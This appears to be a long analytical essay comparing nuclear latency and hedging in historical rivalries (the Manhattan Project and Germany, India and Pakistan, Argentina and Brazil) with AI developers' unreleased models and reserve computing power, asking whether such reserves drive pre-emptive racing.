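# Latent capability and pre-emptive racing: nuclear hedging compared with AI developers

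## Latent capability, hedging and the virtual arms race

A latent capability is the ability to produce or release something soon, held by an actor that has not yet done so. A state has nuclear latency if it could turn its nuclear programme to making weapons but has not. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have been in this position at some point, only ten of which have ever had nuclear weapons. A latent state's neighbours may fear the bomb it could build and prepare to build their own. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also keep capabilities in reserve, such as models they have trained but not yet released. It is an open question whether these reserves make rival developers hurry, as latent nuclear programmes may make rival states hurry.

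### From power station to bomb

The core of a nuclear weapon is fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in usable amounts, and producing them has traditionally been the hardest step in building a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, estimates that a first-generation weapon takes 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

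Two kinds of plant produce this material, and both have civilian uses. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium containing up to about 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 93 per cent. The same machines can make either. In *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, a paper for the non-governmental Nuclear Threat Initiative, John Carlson (2015) finds that no established enrichment technology has an inherent technical barrier to making highly enriched uranium. Most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade is already done by the time uranium is suitable for a power station.

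A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, either for recycling into new fuel or for a bomb. Fuel from a power reactor in normal operation yields poor weapons material because about 55 per cent of its plutonium is the isotope plutonium-239, compared with 93 per cent or more in weapons-grade plutonium. An operator who removes the fuel early gets plutonium with a much higher share of that isotope. Carlson therefore counts large research reactors and unscheduled fuel discharges among the warning signs of a weapons interest.

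A state with enough fissile material still has to turn it into a weapon. Weaponisation includes modelling the design, shaping the high explosives that compress the core, testing the implosion and building a neutron source. The state then needs a means of delivery, usually a ballistic missile, since defenders can shoot down aircraft. Much of this work is ambiguous too. For example, a government that develops long-range rockets may say they are for space exploration.

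Outsiders tend to judge a nuclear programme by its fissile material, because it is the bottleneck and is easier to see and count than the rest. Levite and Dalton (2026) warn in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that this measure can mislead, because a state may have plenty of near-weapons-grade uranium but lag behind on warheads, or the reverse. The IAEA has no routine mandate to inspect work on warheads or missiles.

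Break-out time is the time between deciding to use a latent capability and having the finished product. Nuclear specialists often use the term more narrowly. For example, Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, counts only the time needed to make the fissile material for one device, and notes that weaponising it would take longer. The economist Thomas Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, suggested that the useful answer to whether a government "has" the bomb is a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and by when. He compared this to Switzerland, which he said does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today.

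### Latency and hedging

A state can become latent without meaning to, because an enrichment plant built to fuel its reactors also gives it the basic means of making bomb material. According to Whitlark and Mehta, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain all had latent capabilities but never had a weapons programme. Another 17 latent states had one at some point but never joined the nuclear-armed group.

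A hedging state deliberately builds and keeps a latent capability as an option for later. The idea owes much to the proliferation scholar Ariel Levite, who wrote *Never Say Never Again* (2002/03) to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters expected in the 1960s never appeared. Levite described hedging as a national strategy between pursuing the bomb and giving it up. On this account, many governments that seemed to have failed to build a bomb, or to have given up trying, had settled for keeping the option. Levite gave the United States much of the credit for a political climate that encouraged restraint, but thought that some of these states might abandon that restraint if circumstances changed.

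Carlson distinguishes latency from hedging by intention and by how long a state would take to get a weapon. A latent state might have one some years in the future, while a hedging state would take between several weeks and a few years, a range Carlson takes from Levite. The hedging state is closer because it is already doing some of the work on warheads and missiles.

Writers define latency differently. Levite and Dalton use the word only for capabilities that a state accumulates unintentionally. They also add the category of a threshold state, which could have a nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. Eisenstadt defines hedging as latency plus intent, so latency is the broader term and covers capability regardless of intent. This broader sense is more useful for comparing rivals, because a rival can often see part of a capability but must guess at the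 intention.

Japan shows how hard it is to infer a state's intentions from its nuclear capability. It has enrichment and reprocessing plants and a stock of separated plutonium. Samuels and Schoff (2013), in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, adopt Levite's description of Japan as the most salient example of hedging. They cite a 1969 foreign ministry study which held that the country should keep the potential to make nuclear weapons whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joseph Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* reports that a participant at a 2014 workshop argued instead that Japan had pursued the technology for industry and prestige. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably develop a weapon within months but see little public evidence of an active plan. Albessard (2026) describes Japan's rejection of a weapons programme as a deliberate choice that governments have reaffirmed since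 the 1960s. Some of these readings are compatible, but a nervous neighbour could assume the most threatening one.

### How a virtual race could become a real one

Carlson warns that if several states hedge at once, the result could be "virtual arms races", in which rivals respond to one another's latent capability by building up their own, without yet making weapons. These might then degenerate "very quickly into real arms races", with states leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, at worst, fighting a nuclear war.

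Carlson's warning is conditional, and Carlson gives no example of such a race or estimate of how likely one is. Four years later, Whitlark and Mehta also thought that the spread of latency might produce arms races, but noted that scholars had not yet studied the question systematically. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has since done much to fill that gap. The warning is better treated as a chain of steps, each of which may or may not occur in a given rivalry.

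A virtual arms race starts with an ambiguous capability. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to manufacture nuclear weapons but does not define manufacture. A 1965 Soviet draft would also have forbidden them to "prepare for the manufacture" of weapons, but the final text omitted those words. Carlson argues that governments should read the treaty as if it included them. As things stand, a state can enrich uranium under inspection and claim to be within its rights, and its neighbours cannot prove otherwise from the plant alone.

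A state's neighbours have to judge what it intends to do with its latent capability, and such judgements have tended to overestimate the threat. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, found that intelligence estimates and later studies had often attributed a desire for weapons to states that had little or none. A virtual arms race could therefore begin even if no state was hedging at first. One state might build a plant to generate electricity, a second might misread its purpose and hedge, and the first would then have a real reason to hedge in return.

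Matching a rival's latent capability is attractive to a frightened government because the treaty does not clearly prohibit it and it brings less punishment than a secret bomb programme. According to Whitlark and Mehta, Saudi Arabia began to talk about acquiring a latent capability to balance Iran's after the 2015 nuclear agreement left Iran with its enrichment technology. A government engages in pre-emptive racing when it speeds up its programme because a rival could soon act, rather than because the rival has already acted.

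A crisis would put the most strain on such an arrangement. If war seems near and each side knows that the other could finish a weapon in weeks, the side that waits may come second. Schelling described this danger in a world where the nuclear powers had disarmed but kept their expertise. The first to rearm could bomb its enemy's facilities or demand surrender, so every government would have a reason to rearm early and strike early. "The urge to preempt would dominate," he wrote. Schelling was considering experienced nuclear powers, which could rebuild faster than a typical hedger could build. His argument is somewhat weaker where break-out times are a year or more, which also leaves more time for diplomacy.

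The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group, disputes the argument even for nuclear weapons. It replied that a responsible government would weigh the costs before rearming, and that the temptation to pre-empt is far from irresistible. Governments that fear another state's programme also do not always develop a matching option. Levite and Dalton describe governments that responded to a rival's or an ally's programme with sanctions, sabotage, security guarantees or long delay. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and began a broader campaign in February 2026. Of the many states that considered nuclear weapons between the 1960s and the 1980s, relatively few chose to seek or keep a threshold capability.

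There is also an older argument that matching latent capabilities could keep the peace. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed to spread nuclear plants among several nations. Any government that seized the plants on its territory would then face others able to do the same. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, reads this as a system in which latent states deter one another from building weapons, though he doubts that it would remain stable in a world without nuclear weapons. Schelling considers much the same situation and reaches the opposite conclusion to the 1946 report. Which conclusion is right depends largely on whether a state would notice a rival rushing to build a bomb in time to respond.

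### What "latent" can mean for an AI developer

Pilat recorded that participants in the 2014 workshop could not agree on whether corporations can have a latent nuclear capability. An AI developer clearly can hold back something it is able to release, but this description covers at least three situations with very different break-out times.

The most advanced is an internal model, which the developer has trained and uses but has not released to the public. The main training is over, and the remaining work may be safety testing, some further adjustment and finding enough hardware to serve customers. The developer resembles a state that has made its fissile cores and warhead parts but stores them separately, a "screwdriver turn away" from a bomb. Levite and Dalton regard such a state as arguably past the threshold. An internal model can do useful work for its owner, such as writing software,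 long before any outsider has access to it.

A developer may instead have a training technique that has worked in small experiments but that it has not yet applied with the data and computing power a leading model requires. The break-out time then includes the large training run, and the technique may work less well at that scale.

Computing power and staff held in reserve are furthest from a finished product. A data centre is dual-use in roughly the way an enrichment plant is, since many of the same chips can be used to run existing models for customers or to train a new one. A developer with these reserves may have nothing specific to release, but it could respond quickly once it knew what to build.

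In the AI version of the nuclear chain, one developer would learn or suspect that another has a strong internal model, without knowing whether release is weeks or a year away. It would bring forward its own training and get a model ready, and the two would then be in a virtual arms race. Then a rumoured launch or a large contract would make coming second look worse, and one of them would release early, perhaps with less safety testing than it had planned. The other would follow. A real arms race would begin once they were training and releasing stronger systems in response to one another.

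### Five questions for each rivalry

Whether anything like this has happened is a matter of evidence about particular cases. The same five questions apply to governments and to companies:

1. **What did each side hold?** A finished internal model and a stock of spare chips are both latent capabilities, but they give a rival very different amounts of time.
2. **What did its rivals know?** A secret capability that nobody suspects cannot cause anyone to hurry. A capability that rivals wrongly believe in can.
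3. **What did they change?** Budgets, schedules, staffing and safety tests count for more here than expressions of alarm.
4. **Was the trigger a latent capability or something already shown?** Japan re-examined its nuclear policy after China's first test in 1964 and again after North Korea's break-out in the 2000s, as Samuels and Schoff recount. Both were responses to things that rivals had done. Saudi Arabia's interest in matching Iranian enrichment was a response to something Iran might do.
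5. **How long did it take?** If a developer answers a rival's launch in less time than it takes to train a model, then it must have begun the work before the launch.

The main alternative explanation for racing among AI developers is commercial. Firms want customers and investors, and would race for them whatever capabilities other firms held in reserve. If this is the only motive, developers should adjust their schedules in response to public launches and shifts in demand, and news of a competitor's unreleased model should make little difference. Pre-emptive racing would lead a developer to change its plans before its rival had demonstrated anything. The two motives can operate together, since a company may fear losing customers to a product that does not exist yet.

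Nuclear scholars have faced a similar problem, because governments commonly say they want enrichment or reprocessing for energy. Whitlark and Mehta tested that explanation statistically across the latent states and found that alliances, long-standing rivalries and economic capacity helped explain latency, while energy needs generally did not. There are too few leading AI developers for such a test, so the evidence has to come from individual episodes, and above all from the order of events.

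## Two nuclear rivalries that ended in bombs: the United States and Germany, India and Pakistan

The United States began work on an atomic bomb partly because its scientists feared a German one, but finished it after learning that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. India and Pakistan feared each other's nuclear potential for decades. For about ten years each could assemble weapons but declared none, and then both tested openly in May 1998. Fear of a rival's potential came before the weapons in both cases, but it played a different role in each.

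### What the Allies knew about Germany

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction four years earlier and saw at once that Germany might use fission to make a bomb. In August 1939 he drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which his friend Albert Einstein signed. Einstein (1939) wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He linked this to Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist at a leading Berlin institute whose father was a senior German official. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Einstein also asked Roosevelt to appoint a go-between with the physicists and hinted that they needed money. The letter reached Roosevelt in October, after the war in Europe had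 begun.

More reports followed over the next three years. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, describes the evidence the scientists had. In June 1939 the physicist Siegfried Flügge discussed atomic weapons in a German journal that Americans could read, and that August he published a popular version in a newspaper. Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, arrived in the United States in January 1940 and said that he had been forced out. He reported that practically everyone in Germany who knew about atomic physics or isotope separation was now going in and out of the institute.

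Germany was also acquiring materials. In 1940 it captured a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which slows neutrons and so helps a reactor run. Americans assumed that Germany had seized hundreds or even thousands of tons of uranium ore in Belgium.

American scientists knew many of the Germans personally, which made them more anxious. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist still in Germany, toured the United States in the summer of 1939 and turned down repeated job offers. Most colleagues who spoke to him concluded that he was a nationalist who would help his country in the coming war. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, had worked on poison gas in the First World War.

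Nearly all of this was evidence of capability: it showed that Germany had the people, laboratories and raw materials, but not that its government had decided to build a bomb or had begun the enormous plants needed to make one. Some of it was wrong. In June 1942 Szilard passed on a second-hand report that the Germans had already achieved a chain reaction, which they never did. By then American estimates of the German lead ranged from six months to two or three years. Arthur Compton, a physicist helping to direct the American work, wrote that month that he did not see how the Allies could catch up unless the Germans had overlooked something or military action delayed them.

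### From a letter to a weapons project

Roosevelt's first response was small. He appointed a committee, and its first grant was $6,000 for uranium oxide. Leslie Groves, the army general who later ran the Manhattan Project, estimated that the government had spent only about $300,000 on fission research by November 1941, more than two years after Szilard wrote the letter.

Fear of Germany was probably not enough by itself to secure funding, or the money would have come sooner. Until 1941 the American government lacked a good reason to think that anyone could build a bomb in time for the war. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out how a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 could function. They argued that the best protection against a German bomb would be the threat to reply with a similar one. Their memorandum led Britain to set up the MAUD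 committee, whose favourable report reached American officials in October 1941.

James Conant, a chemist who helped run American war research, recalls that the MAUD report influenced his chief, Vannevar Bush, who helped persuade Roosevelt, more than the lobbying of American physicists did. His recollection appears in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, passages of which the blogger fiefoe (2021) reproduces under the same title. Rhodes also sees signs in a memorandum by Bush that Roosevelt worried less about Germany than about the long-term consequences of so decisive a weapon. On this reading, Roosevelt would have wanted the bomb even if Germany had been a weaker scientific power.

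Roosevelt authorised a stronger committee on 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and the army created the Manhattan Project in August 1942. Szilard and his colleagues pressed the government and worked so fast because they feared Germany. The British calculations and America's entry into the war explain much of the timing of the funding.

### How small the German effort was

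Germany had its own group of fission researchers, the Uranium Club, which came under the Army Ordnance Office when war broke out. About a hundred scientists became involved, according to The New York Review of Books. Until the end of 1941 they kept roughly level with the Americans and the British. A 150-page report then urged the army to move to an industrial effort, but Army Ordnance refused and never reconsidered. Walker (1990) shows in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that it refused because the war was going badly, materials were scarce and a bomb was a distant prospect.

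Germany decided to keep its nuclear research at laboratory scale before the Manhattan Project existed. Many accounts date the decision to June 1942, when Heisenberg and others met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, but Walker places it more than half a year earlier.

The American nuclear program became far larger than the German one. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the wartime German nuclear budget at about 10 million marks. Germany spent 200 times as much on the V-2 rocket, and the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion. German industry produced about 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal during the war, while a single American pilot reactor at Oak Ridge held 100,000 kilograms. *When bad history meets bad journalism*, by the historian Wellerstein (2015), points out that the Germans never built a large enrichment plant or got a reactor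 to sustain a chain reaction.

Historians still disagree about whether this work was a nuclear weapons programme. Walker considers it one and argues that the scientists understood it was leading towards weapons. Popp and colleagues reply that a bomb programme "was never started", because nobody in Germany had worked out how a bomb would function, whereas Frisch and Peierls had done so in Britain. Heisenberg implied after the war that he and his colleagues had steered the research away from weapons for moral reasons. Walker finds no support for this in the documents and asks why they would have tried to prevent a bomb they already thought could not be built before the war ended.

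Germany still had some latent capability, at least at first. Popp and colleagues rule out a uranium bomb, because the enrichment plants would have been beyond the German economy and exposed to bombing. They think a few plutonium bombs might just have been ready in 1944 if a determined project had begun by about mid-1940. But Germany had just beaten France then and saw no need for a new weapon.

German leaders also did not know they were in a race, so the Manhattan Project could not have hurried them. Their intelligence services apparently missed it entirely, although it employed about 125,000 people at its peak. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) recounts that the ten German scientists whom the British interned in 1945 had believed themselves far ahead of the Allies. The British secretly recorded their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. In a transcript reproduced in *What did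 the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), Heisenberg suggests that some "dilettante in America" has fooled the authorities with a bomb that does not really work.

### What the Alsos mission found

The United States spent heavily on its own bomb before it seriously investigated Germany's. In 1942 American scientists gathered what information they could from contacts in Europe. Groves took control of atomic intelligence in the summer of 1943 and set up the Alsos mission. This small team of soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies, searching laboratories and questioning physicists. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the people he was looking for, was its scientific chief from May 1944. He knew nothing about the Manhattan Project's progress, so the Germans could have learned little by capturing him.

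The best evidence came from Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several nuclear scientists at the university. Alsos reached the city in November 1944 and found many papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg, according to HistoryNet. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that Goudsmit concluded Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. He was struck by how little of the work the Germans had kept very secret, which suggested that they had not got far.

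Evidence that was easier to gather had supported the same conclusion for years. Peierls followed the German physics journals early in the war and noticed that prominent nuclear physicists were publishing on other subjects. He inferred that Germany had no crash programme and later called his findings "reassuring". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, saw a German paper which, taken at face value, suggested that the scientists who wrote it were far behind. He warned that it might be a deliberate deception.

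That caution was sensible for any single paper, but a reader who expects a hidden programme can explain away every reassuring sign as concealment. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) goes further, stating that British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, and that the Americans did not accept the little the British said about it. The same account repeats the story of moral refusal that Walker rejects, so the 1943 date should be treated with some caution.

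### Why the work went on

The first American test took place on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes. Popp and colleagues stress its cost and momentum by 1944, as well as the continuing war with Japan. CERN Courier reports that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to go on, though it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

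Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, did question it. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking in 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat had joined the project to deter Hitler, and he asked to leave once it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. The security chief forbade him to discuss those reasons with colleagues, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

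Rotblat asked others why they stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed most of his colleagues had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide.

Rotblat told the National Security Archive that he came to doubt the German threat as soon as he arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944, well before Alsos reached Strasbourg. The Americans had almost unlimited resources and their factories were not being bombed, yet they were still a long way from a weapon. Germany had neither advantage, so he thought it very unlikely to finish first. A developer's own difficulties are evidence of how far a rival can have got, but Rotblat was unusual in using them that way.

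### Was the rival imaginary?

Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, later treated the Manhattan Project as a warning against assuming that a race exists. In a 2018 interview with The Real News Network, he said the Americans had acted on a "plausible assumption" about Germany, with hardly any direct intelligence, and that the assumption was wrong. Ellsberg had made a similar mistake himself while working on nuclear strategy in the late 1950s, when American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four. On this view, well-meaning experts twice sped up the development of dangerous weapons to keep pace with rivals that were not doing what they feared.

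Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* gives the usual reply, that the decision looks mistaken "only with hindsight". Houghton also defends the fear as reasonable given what people knew in 1942. Germany had discovered fission, had excellent physicists and was conquering the places that held the necessary materials. If Germany had got the bomb first, the Allies might have lost the war, so even a modest chance of that justified a large effort. Houghton's history of the following years raises a further difficulty for Ellsberg, because it shows that assuming a rival is far behind can be just as wrong. American intelligence thought the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

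The reply is convincing for the years up to 1942 and much weaker after that. The scientists who started the project had a capable enemy and almost no way to find out what its laboratories were doing. By 1944 they had the German journals, their own experience of how hard the task was and finally the Strasbourg papers, yet the project did not slow down. Ellsberg's lesson therefore applies best to people already in a race, who need to keep checking whether their reason for entering it still holds.

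A correct estimate of Germany's progress might not have prevented the bomb. The American government learned the truth before it had a weapon, and it carried on. If it had known in 1942, many refugee scientists might have stayed away and the work might have taken longer, but Roosevelt's interest in the weapon and the war with Japan would have remained.

### India's test and Pakistan's programme

India and Pakistan each faced a rival whose nuclear work was real. India's concern began with China, which defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964. India already had a Canadian-supplied research reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. On 18 May 1974 it used this plutonium in an underground explosion at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. Indira Gandhi's government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and did not go on to build an arsenal.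 India held no further tests for 24 years.

Pakistan started its bomb programme more than two years before India tested a nuclear device. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who became president in December 1971, gathered Pakistan's scientists in January 1972 and asked them for a bomb. A few weeks earlier, Pakistan had lost a war with India and with it all of East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Bhutto had been arguing since the 1960s that Pakistan would have to match any Indian bomb. He was responding both to defeat by a stronger conventional army and to a weapon that India might build.

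India's 1974 test made Pakistan's programme more urgent and helped bring it centrifuge technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment industry, offered his services to Bhutto that year. He returned home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs, and Pakistan built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. By the mid-1980s the plant could produce weapons-grade uranium. Pakistan also began "cold tests", in which engineers set off a device's conventional explosives without a fissile core.

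India could foresee much of this. Rajiv Gandhi, who became prime minister in 1984, first promoted worldwide nuclear disarmament, then authorised work on deliverable weapons in the late 1980s. This was the kind of virtual arms race that Carlson later warned about.

### Non-weaponised deterrence

During a large Indian military exercise in the winter of 1986–87, both countries moved troops towards the border and war seemed possible. Khan told an Indian journalist in January 1987 that Pakistan had the bomb, though the interview appeared only after the crisis had eased. The two countries confronted each other again in 1990, over the insurgency in Kashmir. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that both crises involved some nuclear signalling and that writers often describe it as "latent or non-weaponised deterrence".

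A government may hesitate to attack a state that can assemble a nuclear weapon quickly, even if that state has no finished weapon on a missile or aircraft. In 1993 the American scholar George Perkovich proposed that India and Pakistan rely on this hesitation as a stable arrangement. Each would be partly protected by the other's fear, and both would avoid much of the cost of a deployed arsenal and the risk that someone might launch a weapon by accident or in panic. Keeping the capability undeclared also suited both governments diplomatically. From 1985 an American law made most aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device.

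The arrangement's obvious weakness was that nobody inspected either side's weapons work, so neither government could tell whether the other's parts were still in separate stores or already assembled. There had become little difference between having a weapon and being able to make one quickly. President George H. W. Bush stopped certifying Pakistan in October 1990, and American aid largely ended.

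Even so, the crises did not produce the open rush to arm that Schelling feared among latent powers. Pakistan probably took further steps towards finished weapons around 1990, but neither country tested one then. It is harder to establish whether latent deterrence kept the peace, since both governments also had ordinary reasons to avoid another war. The race stayed virtual for about a decade after both sides had acquired serious capabilities, and it became open in a year with no comparable military crisis.

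### May 1998

The tests came in quick succession:

- **11 May:** India tested three devices at Pokhran.
- **13 May:** India tested two more.
- **28 May:** Pakistan announced five tests in the Chagai district of Balochistan.
- **30 May:** Pakistan tested one more device at a second site in Balochistan.

Pakistan first tested nuclear devices 17 days after India's first test of May 1998. It could respond so quickly because it already had the devices and had dug the test tunnels years before.

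India decided to test mainly for reasons other than a sudden fear that Pakistan would test first. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, which came to power in March 1998 under Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had campaigned on a promise to introduce nuclear weapons. Testing fulfilled that promise and was popular at home. Officials also thought they had little time left to test, because governments had extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995 and agreed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996. India had refused to sign either treaty. An earlier Indian government had prepared a test in 1995 but held back after American satellites spotted the work.

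In a letter to President Bill Clinton, Vajpayee instead emphasised the threat from a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962, plainly meaning China, and accused it of helping Pakistan to acquire nuclear weapons covertly. Pakistan's test of a new medium-range missile, the Ghauri, on 6 April strengthened the case for a nuclear test, but it came after the election promise. India was responding to both China's decades-old arsenal and Pakistan's latent capability. The change of government explains why India acted in May 1998 better than either of these threats does.

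Pakistan's motive is easier to date, because it had been able to test for years but did so only after India's tests on 11 May. Clinton then repeatedly urged Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif not to test and offered aid in return. Opposition politicians, including the former prime minister Benazir Bhutto, demanded a test. On 18 May India's home minister, L. K. Advani, said that India's new status had changed the situation in Kashmir and warned Pakistan to take note. Doing nothing would have made the government look weak to voters, and Pakistan's generals could not be sure that India still believed in their untested weapons. After the first Pakistani tests, Sharif said that his country had settled the score.

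Pakistan therefore began its nuclear programme in response to India's latent capability, and the period of restraint ended when India tested openly and Pakistan tested in response.

### The five questions answered

| Question | United States and Germany, 1939–1945 | India and Pakistan, 1972–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| What did each side hold? | Germany had leading physicists, uranium and heavy water, but no working reactor. The United States had similar knowledge and far greater industrial resources. | India had plutonium and a tested device from 1974. Pakistan had weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. By about 1990 each could assemble weapons. |
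| What did its rivals know? | Americans knew about German people and materials, but not that the army had kept the work small. Germany knew almost nothing about the American project. | Each side broadly knew that the other had a weapons capability, but could not check how ready it was. |
| What did they change? | The United States eventually spent $2 billion and built whole industrial towns. Germany changed nothing in response. | Pakistan built an enrichment plant. India turned a single test into a weapons programme. Both later tested openly. |
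| Was the trigger latent or already shown? | A latent capability, which Americans greatly overestimated after 1942. | A latent capability for Pakistan's decision in 1972, and a demonstrated one for its tests in 1998. India's tests had mixed causes, including domestic politics. |
| How long did it take? | Nearly six years from Szilard's letter to the first test, and about three from the creation of the Manhattan Project. | About 26 years from Bhutto's decision to Pakistan's first test, but only 17 days from India's 1998 test to Pakistan's reply. |

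The American case is the clearer example of pre-emptive racing, because the United States was not responding to any capability Germany had shown. The United States also knew less about Germany than India and Pakistan knew about each other. India and Pakistan moved more slowly, and once India had tested a bomb, Pakistan needed only a political decision to test its own.

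## Argentina and Brazil, and the wider record of states that stopped short of a bomb

Around 1980 Argentina and Brazil had much in common with India and Pakistan. They were neighbours and long-standing rivals, neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both were secretly learning to enrich uranium. Yet by the end of 1991 they had agreed to let each other's experts inspect all their nuclear material, and neither built a weapon. Most other states with latent capabilities have also stopped short of a bomb. Anyone who looks only at the rivalries that ended in weapons will overestimate how often a virtual arms race becomes a real one.

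### Two secret enrichment programmes

Generals ruled Brazil from 1964 to 1985 and Argentina from 1976 to 1983. The two governments competed for influence in South America and quarrelled for much of the 1970s over Itaipu, a giant dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building upstream of Argentina on the Paraná river. Argentina had the more advanced nuclear programme, with a power reactor running from 1974. In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

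As foreign suppliers tightened their rules, Argentina and Brazil began developing their own technology. In 1978 Argentina started work on a small enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. It used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter isotope crosses slightly more easily. The Brazilian navy began developing centrifuges in 1979 and first enriched a small amount of uranium in 1982. Its work was part of a "parallel programme" that Brazil kept outside the international inspections covering its German equipment.

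Brazilian officials saw political value in nuclear technology whether or not it led to a bomb. In a secret 1978 document quoted in Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Brazil's National Security Council said it expected nuclear latency to increase the country's "political, economic bargaining power".

In May 1982, when Argentina was losing the Falklands War to Britain, the staff of the US National Security Council warned that a humiliating defeat would make an Argentine bomb almost certain. Their memorandum, which Fuhrmann quotes in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, predicted that Argentina and Brazil would both "seek ultimate security in nuclear arsenals". Argentina surrendered in June, but neither country built a bomb.

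On 18 November 1983 Carlos Castro Madero, the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission, announced that a plant at Pilcaniyeu had enriched uranium on a pilot scale. The military government had three weeks left in office. Its president, Reynaldo Bignone, had written to the Brazilian president, João Figueiredo, so that Figueiredo would not learn of the plant from the newspapers.

The announcement cannot have started Brazil's centrifuge programme, which was already four years old. Each government had been responding to what the other might become able to do, and to foreign suppliers who had become unreliable. Their rivalry was therefore a virtual arms race, though a slow and fairly mild one.

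### From announcements to visits

The two governments had begun to settle their differences before either revealed an enrichment plant. In 1979 they signed an agreement with Paraguay that ended the dispute over the dam, and in May 1980 Figueiredo signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in Buenos Aires. Both countries also objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else.

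Civilian presidents took over in both countries, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina in December 1983 and José Sarney in Brazil in March 1985. They met in November 1985 at Foz do Iguaçu, on the Brazilian side of the border, and issued a joint declaration that their nuclear programmes were peaceful. They also set up a working group of diplomats and nuclear officials. Argentina had wanted mutual inspections, but Brazil was not ready for them.

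The presidents of Argentina and Brazil visited each other's most sensitive nuclear plants. Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. That September, before announcing it publicly, Sarney told Alfonsín that Brazil had enriched uranium with its own centrifuges. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's centrifuge plant at Iperó in April 1988, and Sarney toured an Argentine reprocessing laboratory at Ezeiza later that year. The experts who came along could judge a plant's size and purpose, although walking through it would not reveal how much uranium it had produced. A government that had shown its plant to a rival on television would also have found it awkward to make the programme secret again.

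Besides its centrifuges, Brazil had what looked like a nuclear test site. In 1986 a newspaper revealed that the military had dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo, an air force base in the Amazon. President Fernando Collor closed the shaft in front of cameras in September 1990. Two months later he and his Argentine counterpart, Carlos Menem, announced a common system for accounting for nuclear material.

Argentina and Brazil signed a treaty at Guadalajara, Mexico, in July 1991 that committed both countries to exclusively peaceful uses of nuclear energy. It banned even "peaceful" nuclear explosions, the label India had used for its 1974 test, and created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). A further agreement that December brought in the IAEA, which now inspects the same plants. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in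 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

### What the inspectors count

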